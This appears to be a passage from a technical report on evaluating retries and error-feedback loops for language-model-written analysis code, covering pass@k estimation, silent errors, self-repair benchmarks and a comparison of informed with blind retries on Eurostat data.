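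It is tempting to put the measured success rate $m/n$ into the simple formula instead, but this gives results that are too low. Take a task with $p = 0.5$, for which the true pass@2 is 75%, and make two attempts:

| Successes in two attempts | Probability | Simple formula with m/n | Unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 75% |

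The simple formula is wrong in the middle row because it allows the same failed program to be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when $n$ was more than five times $k$.

For a set of tasks, the evaluator must calculate the estimate for each task and then average the estimates. Pooling all attempts into one success rate first would repeat the error of predicting 99% when the answer is 76%.

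The estimator works only for $k$ up to $n$. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that success counts from $n$ attempts per task do not, in general, determine pass@k for larger $k$, however many tasks the experiment includes. They applied this result to data from Brown and colleagues, who made 10,000 attempts at each task. With only 16 attempts per task, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts would have been uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

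For small retry budgets, a bound from the same paper is more useful. If 20% of tasks fail all five attempts, the failure rate with ten attempts is between 4% and 20%, ignoring sampling error in the 20%. It is 4% if all tasks are equally hard, since $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and 20% if the unsolved tasks are impossible for the model. The bound uses only the share of tasks that failed every attempt. Knowing how many attempts succeeded on each task can narrow the range, but in general does not determine the exact rate.

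### Retries triggered only by visible failures

Pass@k assumes there is a way to recognise a successful attempt. HumanEval uses tests for this. Without tests, a correct answer may be among the attempts, but nobody knows which one it is. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer mathematics problems repeatedly. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They also tried three automatic ways of picking one answer, such as taking the most frequent. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

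An analysis harness usually accepts the first program that runs and prints output in the required form, without comparing attempts. The following original calculation, which is not a published result, shows what retries achieve under this rule.

Let each attempt give a correct result with probability $c$, a silent error with probability $s$ and a visible failure with probability $f$, where $c+s+f=1$. The harness makes attempt number $i$ only if the previous $i-1$ attempts all failed visibly, which has probability $f^{i-1}$. The chance of getting a correct result on exactly that attempt is $c f^{i-1}$. Adding this up over $k$ attempts gives the share of correct results:

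$$c + cf + cf^2 + \dots + cf^{k-1} = c\,\frac{1-f^k}{1-f}.$$

Replacing $c$ with $s$ gives the share of silent errors, and the two shares add up to the execution success rate, $1-f^k$. As $k$ grows, $f^k$ approaches 0. Since $1-f = c+s$, the share of correct results approaches a ceiling of

$$\frac{c}{c+s}.$$

With $c = 0.50$, $s = 0.25$ and $f = 0.25$, the outcomes are:

| Attempts allowed | Execution success | Correct results | Silent errors |
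|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 62.5% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 65.6% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 66.6% | 33.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Three attempts remove nearly all the crashes, but almost a third of the results are now wrong. In every row, two thirds of accepted results are correct, because retries replace visible failures with the same mixture of correct and wrong results that first attempts produce. Retries therefore increase silent errors as well as correct results.

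The calculation assumes that $c$, $s$ and $f$ are the same for every task and every attempt, and that attempts are independent. Blind retries can come close to this if the sampling settings produce enough variety. An informed retry may change all three probabilities. The calculation also assumes that the harness never rejects a correct program, or that $f$ includes such rejections.

Necula's counts allow a rough check of the formula. In 90 runs with the metadata card and one attempt, the model produced 46 correct results, 23 silent errors and 21 visible failures. From these counts, the formula predicts 66% correct for three blind attempts, but Necula measured 77%, or 69 of 90. Much of the gap comes from luck on the first attempt: 59 of the 69 correct results came before any retry, compared with 46 in the single-attempt runs, although the prompt was the same. The harness sent the request again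 in 15 failed runs and got 10 correct results, or 67%. The formula predicts 63% for those runs, but with only 15 of them, the close agreement is partly luck too.

In practice tasks differ in difficulty, so late successes are less trustworthy than early ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed the ordinary HumanEval tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to find wrong programs among those that had passed. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and wrong programs were more likely to pass the ordinary tests on the hard problems that remained.

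They also built a mathematical model of this effect. With values taken from Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept a quarter of all wrong programs. Under these conditions, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. A harness should therefore record the attempt on which it accepted each result.

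Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong result does compared with the benefit of a correct one. In the example with $c = 0.50$ and $s = 0.25$, each retry is twice as likely to give a correct result as a wrong one. If a wrong result does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, stopping with an error message is better than trying again. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts from 200 programs per problem. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even with free computing. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. When the harm was smaller, the best number varied widely, because in some models the share of wrong programs rose only slowly.

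The ceiling also limits what a cheap model can achieve. With $c = 0.50$ and $s = 0.25$, unlimited retries reach 66.7%, which is less than a better model achieves if it is right 70% of the time on its first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found that many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they tried. On SWE-bench Lite, however, where the bug reports come with tests, five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved more problems than one by GPT-4o (29.6% against 24.0%) and cost less than a third as much.

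A better check raises the ceiling by turning silent errors into visible failures. If the harness in the example gains a check that catches four fifths of the silent errors, $s$ falls to 0.05 and $f$ rises to 0.45. Three attempts then give 82.6% correct results instead of 65.6%, and 8.3% silent errors instead of 32.8%. The line that stops a program when all event weights are zero is a check of this kind.

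Checks can also reject correct programs. In a set of 122 competition problems that Brown and colleagues used, the tests for 35 rejected solutions listed as correct, often because a problem had several valid answers and the tests accepted only one. Retries can partly make up for this. If the new check also rejected one correct program in ten, three attempts would still give 78.8% correct results. But if a check rejects every correct program for a task, every attempt fails until the budget runs out or a wrong program passes.

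### Chains of steps

An analysis pipeline succeeds only if every step does. If each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Allowing one independent retry per step raises each step's probability to $1-0.05^2 = 0.9975$ and the chain's to 97.5%. Restarting the whole chain once instead would raise it only to 84%, because the second run must again complete all ten steps.

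Silent errors also accumulate, and retries don't fix them. If 3% of finished steps contain one, only $0.97^{10}$, or 74%, of finished ten-step chains have none. The pipeline with retries finishes 97.5% of the time, but it finishes without a silent error only 72% of the time. For 95% of finished chains to have no silent errors, the rate per step must fall to about 0.5%.

The same calculation gives poor odds for long chains even when each step is very reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% reliability per step, the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), however, concludes from the same formula that small improvements in already reliable steps allow much longer chains. For example, raising reliability from 99% to 99.5% per step doubles that length to 138 steps.

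Multiplying the three stage rates from the particle-physics study (58%, 88% and 74%) gives 38% for the whole analysis. This figure is only illustrative, because Gendreau-Distler and colleagues tested the stages separately. Applying the retry formula to these rates would not make sense, because they already include the corrections.

Steps in a real pipeline are rarely independent. If each of ten steps has a 3% chance of a silent error, the share of chains free of error can range from 70%, if no two errors ever occur in the same chain, to 97%, if errors always occur together, for example because one badly formatted file causes an error in every step. Independent errors would give 74%, near the lower end.

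An early mistake may also make later ones more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and knowledge they needed but inserted wrong outputs into the record of their earlier work. The models' later accuracy fell. Most other evidence for this effect is observational, so hard tasks may explain both the first mistake and the later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent runs, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline but not an established law. It reports that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

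*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* replaces the simple product with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an undetected error, or beyond repair. A contaminated run can become clean again if the agent finds the error. In this model, long-run survival depends mainly on how often contaminated runs recover.

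## How much error feedback raises success, round by round

The formulas for repeated attempts treat each new attempt as a fresh draw. In an informed retry, the model instead revises its failed program with the help of the error message. Programmers also call this self-repair or self-debugging, and the procedure fits in a few lines:

```python
program = write(task)
for attempt in range(1, budget + 1):
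    result = run(program)
    if result.ok:
        return result
    if attempt < budget:
        program = revise(task, program, result.error)
return "failed"
```

The model performs `write` and `revise`, and the harness handles the other steps. In programming experiments, `result.ok` usually means the program passed a set of tests, but in an analysis pipeline it usually means only that the program ran and printed output in the required form.

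### Self-Debug, 2023

Earlier systems for repairing programs needed a model trained specially for the purpose. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, showed that a general language model could repair its own code after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. In a full round of their method, the model writes a program, explains it in words and then receives feedback on whether it is correct. They tried several kinds of feedback on three tasks: translating C++ functions into Python, solving short Python exercises from a collection called MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), and writing database queries to answer questions from a collection called Spider. GPT-4 got these percentages right:

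| Feedback to the model | Translation | MBPP | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| A notice that the program is wrong | 80.9 | 78.8 | 73.4 |
| Test results | 88.8 | 80.6 | No tests |
| The above plus the model's explanation of its code | 90.4 | 80.4 | 73.6 |

On translation, the bare notice raised the score by 3.6 points and the test results raised it by 11.5. On MBPP, the notice raised the score by 6.0 points and the test results raised it by 7.8, so most of the improvement there did not require details of the failure.

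Spider is the closest of the three to data analysis because its questions come without tests, so the model had to judge for itself whether a query was right. Codex gained the most, at 2.8 points, and GPT-4 gained almost nothing. Chen, Lin and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds of debugging, but most successful repairs took three or fewer.

### Seven models and five attempts

Arimbur tested newer models with a plainer version of the loop, in which the repair prompt had no worked examples. Seven models attempted the 164 problems of HumanEval and 257 problems from MBPP, with up to four repairs per problem. The table gives the cumulative percentage of problems solved at each stage.

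| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | 1 repair | 2 repairs | 4 repairs | MBPP, first attempt | 1 repair | 2 repairs | 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
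| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

Every model improved on both collections, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. Even the smallest model benefited, whereas in older work that Arimbur cites, weaker models often gained nothing from repair or got worse.

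Adding up Arimbur's HumanEval counts for all seven models gives the success rate of each round among the problems that were still unsolved:

| Repair | Still unsolved | Solved in this round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| Second | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| Third | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| Fourth | 114 | 4 | 4% |

The overall recovery rate is 52%, or 119 of 229. It ranged from 30% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

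The shares can fall even if the model repairs code just as well in later rounds, because the easy tasks drop out first. Independent attempts produce the same pattern. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the share solved in each round falls from 61% to 17% and then to 10%. In Verma's experiment, which included blind retries, the first two retries brought 46% to 53% of the attainable gain, and returns were close to zero by the seventh.

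A large gain from repair can also reflect a poor first attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval but finished well behind Flash. Its first score was low partly because its reasoning text was mixed with its code, and the harness could not always extract the program. Qwen3 had the same trouble when Arimbur switched on its reasoning mode. Its gain from repair rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points, but its final score fell from 92.7% to 89.0%. In a small trial on 50 harder competition problems, Flash solved none at first, partly because it had trouble with the required input and output format, and eight after repairs. A better parser or clearer format instructions might have made some of these repairs unnecessary.

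HumanEval and MBPP are easy by current standards, and the same tests trigger the repairs and grade the final program. Most of the first attempts that failed on HumanEval ran normally but returned a wrong value. A typical analysis harness has no such tests, so it would have accepted those programs without any repair.

### Which errors a model can repair

Arimbur also sorted the failures by type. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of wrong answers. On MBPP, they repaired about 63% of wrong answers, perhaps because its problems are shorter.

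Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found a similar order on harder problems. They gave four models 450 exercises from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and picked the 32 that the models failed most often. Each model then had up to ten attempts at each of the 32, in both Python and Java, and every new prompt contained all the earlier programs and their feedback. Zhang and Kothari count an error as fixed if the next program passes more tests than the last one, even if it still fails some.

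| Type of failure | Arimbur, HumanEval: eventually repaired | Zhang and Kothari: next program passed more tests |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | About 77% | Not separate |
| Syntax or compile error | About 66% | 88% (Java only, 15 of 17) |
| Crash while running | Not comparable | 83% in Python, 24% in Java |
| Wrong answer | About 45% | 34% in Python, 35% in Java |
| Too slow | Not given | 19% in Python, 21% in Java |

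The crash figures come from only 29 cases in Python and 17 in Java, while the wrong-answer figures come from more than 500 in each language.

The order makes sense given what the messages contain. A `NameError` includes the undefined name and the line where the program stopped. After a wrong answer, Zhang and Kothari's harness returned the failing input with the expected and actual outputs, but the model still had to find the mistake in its reasoning. After a timeout, the harness returned only a request for a faster algorithm. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs in a row that timed out, and nine of them passed the same share of the tests, 99.56%.

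This is fairly good news for analysis pipelines, because many of the crashes that a harness can detect come with specific error messages. But an analysis harness could not have given the feedback that LeetCode provided on wrong answers, because nobody knows the expected output.

The experiment compared two pairs of models. Each pair had one reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers, and one model without this training. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, fixed 52% to 60% of their wrong answers from one attempt to the next and kept improving over the rounds. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini fixed 24% to 31% and mostly stopped improving after one or two rounds.

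The total gains in this study probably overstate the effect of feedback. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 32 problems in the initial test and 69% within ten attempts in one calibration run. But Zhang and Kothari chose the problems because models failed them in that initial test, and some of those failures were bad luck that a second try would have corrected even without feedback. They also raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 for three of the models. The contrast between the two kinds of model is more reliable, because all four models went through the same loop.

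### When the error message fills a gap in the prompt

Some repairs succeed because the error message contains information that the first prompt should have included. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested several existing programming tools with three inexpensive models and allowed ten repairs. One tool, OpenCodeInterpreter, had two versions, one with the tests in the first prompt and one without. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6% on average with the tests and by 871%, nearly tenfold, without them. The larger gain came mostly from learning what the tests required. From the third repair on, the two versions behaved almost identically.

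Across all the tools, the first three or four repairs brought most of the achievable gain. How success rose from one repair to the next depended more on the tool than on the model. However, Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every run, so small differences may be noise.

The same substitution appears in a data-analysis experiment. Stuij (2026), in *LLM-DSF*, a master's thesis, had a 32-billion-parameter open model write programs to predict temperatures from Dutch weather records. The harness could add metadata to the prompt (column types, ranges and similar facts) and could send failed programs back with their error messages, up to a limit of three. Stuij ran every combination of settings ten times. Grouping the 80 runs by these two settings gives the following numbers of programs that ran and produced a score:

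| | No error feedback | Error feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No metadata | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Metadata | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Error feedback made 14 more runs out of 20 succeed when the prompt had no metadata, but only four more when it did. A harness that starts with a poor prompt will therefore show a large gain from retries, even though a five-line data schema could have provided much of that gain before the first attempt.

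Neither setting had a measurable effect on prediction accuracy among the runs that finished. The test was weak because accuracy varied widely and some combinations had few or no finished runs, but the result fits the general pattern that fixing crashes does not by itself improve the analysis.

### The wording of the repair prompt

Arimbur compared three repair prompts. With the minimal prompt, the model received the error and a request for a corrected function. With the explain-then-fix prompt, it had to describe the bug in a sentence or two before correcting it. With the step-by-step prompt, it had to say what the error meant, what had caused it and how to fix it. The table shows the percentage-point gain on HumanEval after two repairs.

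| Model | Minimal | Explain, then fix | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Incomplete | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.3 |

The step-by-step prompt did best for every model, so it probably does help, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. The first score of Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 81.1% to 84.1% across the three runs, even though the repair prompt did not affect first attempts and the temperature was 0. With the minimal prompt, the same model gained 6.7 points from two repairs here, compared with 8.0 in Arimbur's main experiment.

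### The Debugging Decay Index and fresh starts

If later repairs rarely succeed, a harness may do better to discard the failed program and start again. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, proposed a way to choose the moment. They describe the falling returns with an exponential curve,

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Here $E_0$ is the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt, and $E(t)$ is the effectiveness of repair number $t$, roughly the share of still-unsolved problems that this repair solves. The decay rate $\lambda$ comes from fitting the curve to a model's results. Effectiveness halves every $\ln 2/\lambda$ repairs, so a larger $\lambda$ means a faster decline.

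The user picks a tolerable loss of effectiveness, $\theta$ percent. The formula for the restart point is

$$t_\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{100}{100-\theta},$$

rounded up to a whole number. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, for example, has $\lambda = 0.97$. For a loss of 50% the formula gives 0.7, so the harness should restart after one repair, and for a loss of 80% it gives 1.7, or two repairs. Qwen2.5-Coder, with $\lambda = 0.46$, gets two and four repairs.

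Adnan and Kuhn calculated the index for 18 models on HumanEval. The curve fitted 13 of them very well and three poorly, though a good fit is not very hard to get with at most six points per model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything within about two attempts, which left too few points to fit.

They describe the decline as a loss of debugging capability, but the curve alone cannot establish that, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the whole effect. In the example of such a mixture, the drop from 61% to 17% corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 1.3. The steepest decline in the study, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a $\lambda$ of 1.33.

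The experiment with restarts is better evidence. At the restart point, the harness cleared the conversation and sent only the original problem, while the total stayed at six attempts. Adnan and Kuhn tested nine models this way, each with two values of $\theta$. The final score rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons and fell by one problem in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 72.6% to 82.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 84.1% to 92.1%. Models that already scored above 90% gained at most three points.

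The number of attempts was the same with and without restarts, so extra attempts cannot explain these gains. The failed program in the prompt may have reduced the models' performance, as Verma's results also suggest. But the experiment does not show that the index finds the best moment to restart, because it compared restarting only with not restarting, and the restart points came from the same HumanEval problems as the final scores. A harness builder could reasonably use a simpler rule and restart after one or two failed repairs.

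### Results from newer models

Recent models still gain a lot from error feedback when the only goal is to make a program run. In *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote Python scripts to build 212 objects in Blender, a 3D modelling program. If a script failed, the harness sent back the code and a shortened traceback, at most twice. Average execution success across 11 models rose from 69% to 97%. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 91% to 100%, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also reached 100%. Most of the repaired faults were calls that did not match Blender 5.0's interface, the same kind of fault as calling a renamed `pandas` method by its old name, and they needed only small local changes.

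This setting resembles an unattended analysis because only a visible failure triggered a retry. In a further test, full coding agents such as Claude Code could run and edit their scripts freely for up to 15 minutes, and they also achieved nearly perfect execution success. But the agents' shapes were no closer to the reference than those from a single prompt, on the objects that both managed to build.

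*Mind the Gap* (2026) shows a similar gap on an office-software exam. Two coding agents reached execution success of 98% to 99%, but the better one, Codex with GPT-5.5, earned an overall score of only 68.8%. That was 32.6 points more than GPT-5.5 achieved with a single reply. The agents also had more tools and up to an hour per task, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from error feedback.

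Each round still helps less than the one before. In *Asuka-Bench* (2026), which gives coding agents three rounds to satisfy a loosely specified request, every model fixed a larger share of its failed tasks in the second round than in the third.

The most recent results, from November 2026, concern finite element programs, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) compared single replies from six models with code the same models produced through two agents that let them run and revise it. The agents could write their own tests but did not have the reference answers, which makes the study more relevant to data analysis than HumanEval. With the simpler agent, the share of correct programs from DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 32.9% to 65.9%. For Claude Opus 5, the chance of at least one correct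 program in three trials rose from 90.6% to 96.5%, and the chance that all three were correct rose from 65.9% to 77.1%.

Agents sometimes did worse than single replies. Among 102 combinations of model and task, the simpler agent did better on 41 and worse on 12. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, did better on 31 and worse on 18, partly because 83 of its 510 trials hit a token or time limit. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single replies but ran out of tokens in all five trials with OpenHands. The simpler agent could submit a program only if its latest run had ended with return code 0, yet 146 of the 501 submitted programs were wrong.

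### Why one attempt is the wrong comparison

Most of these gains come from comparing several attempts with one, so they include the effect of the extra attempts as well as that of the error message. Some of Stuij's 14 rescued runs, for example, might also have succeeded with a second program written from the original prompt alone.

Arimbur comes closer to separating the two by comparing four models' informed retries on HumanEval with their pass@5 from five independent programs.

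| Model | Informed retries | Five independent programs | Tokens, informed retries | Tokens, independent programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, informed retries raised success by 9.8 points over a single attempt, while independent programs raised it by 12.8, so the extra attempts alone could account for the whole improvement from informed retries. Informed retries did better than independent programs for Scout, by six problems out of 164, and for the 70B model, by four. Arimbur concludes that error messages become more valuable as models become more capable.

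That conclusion is uncertain because the temperature was 0 for the informed retries and 0.8 for the independent programs. As the paper acknowledges, the difference between the two columns therefore combines the effect of the error message with the effect of temperature. Blind retries can't serve as a control at temperature 0, since the same prompt would generally produce the same program. Almost any addition to the prompt, even an uninformative one, could produce a new program, and its success could be mistaken for a benefit of feedback.

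The token comparison is also unfair, because the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the independent approach always generated five programs, even when the first was correct. Arimbur's figures work out to about 280 tokens per independent program for Llama 3.3 70B. If 136 of the 164 problems succeeded on the first attempt, as they did at temperature 0, a blind loop that stopped at the first success would need at most 276 programs, or about 78,000 tokens. That is less than the 112,000 for informed retries, although hard problems may need longer programs than average.

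An experiment can isolate the effect of the error message only if retries with and without the message use the same temperature, retry budget and stopping rule.

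## Retries with and without the error message on data-analysis tasks

The control for an experiment on error feedback is a second harness that uses the same starting prompt and settings but makes only blind retries, which give the model no information about the failure. Apart from chance, any difference between the two harnesses' scores comes from that information, which is usually the failed program, a notice that it failed and the error message.

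In the unemployment example, some retries without the error message would spell `labour_force` correctly by chance, so the message's benefit is only the additional repairs that occur when it is included.

The experimenter can let each harness write its own first programs, as it would in normal use, but one may then get better first programs by chance. To remove this difference, the experimenter can collect failed programs beforehand and have both harnesses continue from the same ones.

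### Repair against fresh programs at equal cost

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied an earlier form of the question, whether the computing used for repairs would have solved more problems if used to generate fresh programs. They gave Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 problems from HumanEval and from APPS, a harder collection of programming exercises. For each problem, they sampled $n$ initial programs and, if none passed the tests, requested $r$ repairs of each. Because this could produce up to $n + nr$ programs, they compared the result with pass@k for $k = n + nr$ fresh programs.

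Repairing programs sometimes solved slightly more problems than generating new ones, and sometimes fewer. On APPS, GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many problems with ten initial programs and one repair of each as with 20 new programs and no repair. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 new programs. Generating more initial programs helped more than making more repairs of each, probably because at least one initial program was then more likely to be nearly right. Repair had little or no benefit at small budgets.

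It was also hard to predict when repair would work better than writing a fresh program. Models repaired programs more often on easy problems, but fresh programs also succeeded more often on those problems. Measuring the budget in programs slightly favors repair, because it leaves out the tokens the model uses to explain the bug before each repair. Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis with a token budget and found the same overall trends.

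GPT-4 was worse than human programmers at explaining the bugs in its code. When human programmers explained the bugs in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 used its own explanations. Of the 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the human programmers'.

These experiments show whether repair as a whole is worth the resources it uses, but they do not isolate the effect of the error message, because the repair prompt also contained the failed program.

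### Four conditions on Eurostat data

In September 2026, Necula ran the equal-budget comparison on 30 data-analysis questions. They covered seven Eurostat datasets on subjects such as population, prices and energy. Some asked for a single figure, such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates, and others for a time series or a ranking of countries. Each question named the dataset to use, so the model did not have to find it.

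Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 runs. The harness randomized the order of the conditions and questions. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task and the output contract, and in the second it also contained the metadata card. Both allowed one attempt. The other two conditions used the same prompt as the second but allowed up to three attempts. One gave the model diagnostics after each visible failure, and the other used blind retries.

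| Condition | Attempts allowed | Execution success | Correct results | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1 | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Task and metadata | 1 | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Metadata, informed retries | 3 | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Metadata, blind retries | 3 | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

Retries with diagnostics and retries without them each produced 69 correct results out of 90. When Necula paired the runs by question and repetition, 12 pairs were correct only with diagnostics and 12 only without. The difference in the share of correct results is zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.2 to 13.3 percentage points.

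The claim in the paper's abstract that diagnostics "contributed nothing beyond the retry budget" is stronger than the data allow, as the paper's discussion of the interval shows. Diagnostics could affect only runs in which the first program failed visibly, and the informed condition had 20 of these. At the success rate of the blind retries, about 13 of the 20 would have ended in a correct result anyway. Perfect diagnostics would have corrected the other seven and raised the score by about seven points. That is well inside the interval, so an experiment of this size could not have distinguished perfect diagnostics from useless ones by the overall score.

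Among the retried runs, 14 of 20 with diagnostics ended in a correct result (70%), compared with 10 of 15 without them (67%). The margin of error on that three-point difference is about 30 points either way, so the results rule out a very large benefit or harm from diagnostics but not a moderate one.

The gap in execution success, 100% against 96.7%, comes from three runs. One ended in an internal error at Anthropic's servers, which no error message about the code could have prevented. In the other two, the static checker rejected the program because it imported `sys`, a standard Python module that the harness did not allow. An error message should help with this kind of failure, because if it names the forbidden module, the model can delete that line, whereas a blind retry works only if the model happens to leave the import out.

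Only three runs reached a third attempt. Runs averaged 1.233 attempts with diagnostics and 1.189 without, which works out to 21 retries across the 20 runs that needed one with diagnostics, and 17 across 15 without. The third attempt fixed the one program that reached it with diagnostics. The two that reached it without diagnostics were the two that failed on `sys`.

The diagnostics in this experiment described crashes, rejected imports and malformed output, but never indicated whether a figure was right. *CausalVerify* (2026), a test of causal analyses written by language models, also flagged wrong answers. When a program ran but gave a wrong answer, the harness reported that the estimate and its standard error were outside the accepted range, but not by how much or in which direction. One repair call then corrected both figures in only 11.1% of cases. Among programs that had failed to run,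 where the model received the error message, the share was 16.1%.

### What the metadata contributed

The metadata card raised the share of correct results by 23.3 points, from 27.8% to 51.1%, without any retry. The confidence interval, 8.9 to 37.8 points, is wide but excludes zero.

Most of this gain came from better filters. A Eurostat dataset holds many series, and a program selects one using short codes for attributes such as age group and unit. Without the card, 39 of the 90 runs ran without errors but selected the wrong data. With the card, only four did. The number of visible failures hardly changed, with 19 without the card and 21 with it.

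Retries are a poor substitute for such a card because the model cannot guess a code it has never seen. *SilentProbe* (2026) observed this in agents that queried online services. One service filed information security under the term `it`. The agents tried `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec`, and each query returned zero rows. Altogether, 94 of 192 runs ended on a response with no rows. The agent tried another value in only 11 of them, and none of the 11 found any data. In one case the agent dropped the filter and received more than 42 million rows.

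### Where the 25.6 points came from

Both retry conditions scored 25.6 points higher than the single attempt with metadata. Necula attributes this gain to the retry budget, but the paper's counts suggest that the budget had a smaller effect. The breakdown below is this report's interpretation of those counts, not a published result.

| | One attempt | Informed retries | Blind retries |
|---|---|---|---|
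| First program ran and printed valid output | 69 | 70 | 74 |
| First program gave a correct result | 46 | 55 | 59 |
| Runs with at least one retry | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Correct results after a retry | 0 | 14 | 10 |
| Correct results in all | 46 | 69 | 69 |

Each column covers 90 runs with the same prompt. The retries themselves added 14 and 10 correct results, or about 16 and 11 percentage points. As with the blind retries, the rest of the 25.6 points comes from luckier first attempts, which the retry budget cannot have caused.

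Assuming the runs are independent, two sets of 90 answers to the same prompt would differ by as much as 46 correct versus 59 about one time in twenty, which is unusual but not alarming. Pooling the three conditions gives a better estimate of the gain from retries. Of the 270 first programs, 160 were correct (59%) and 56 failed in a way that triggers a retry (21%). Retries corrected 24 of 35 such failures, so they should add about 14 percentage points.

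Much of what retries achieved here was to get around one rule of the harness, which rejected programs that imported `sys`. In the single-attempt condition with metadata, this rule caused 15 of the 21 visible failures. Python programmers commonly use `sys` to set an exit code or print to the error stream, and importing it has no bearing on whether the analysis is right. If the harness had allowed the import, and those 15 programs had been correct as often as the others that ran, the condition would have scored 62% instead of 51%.

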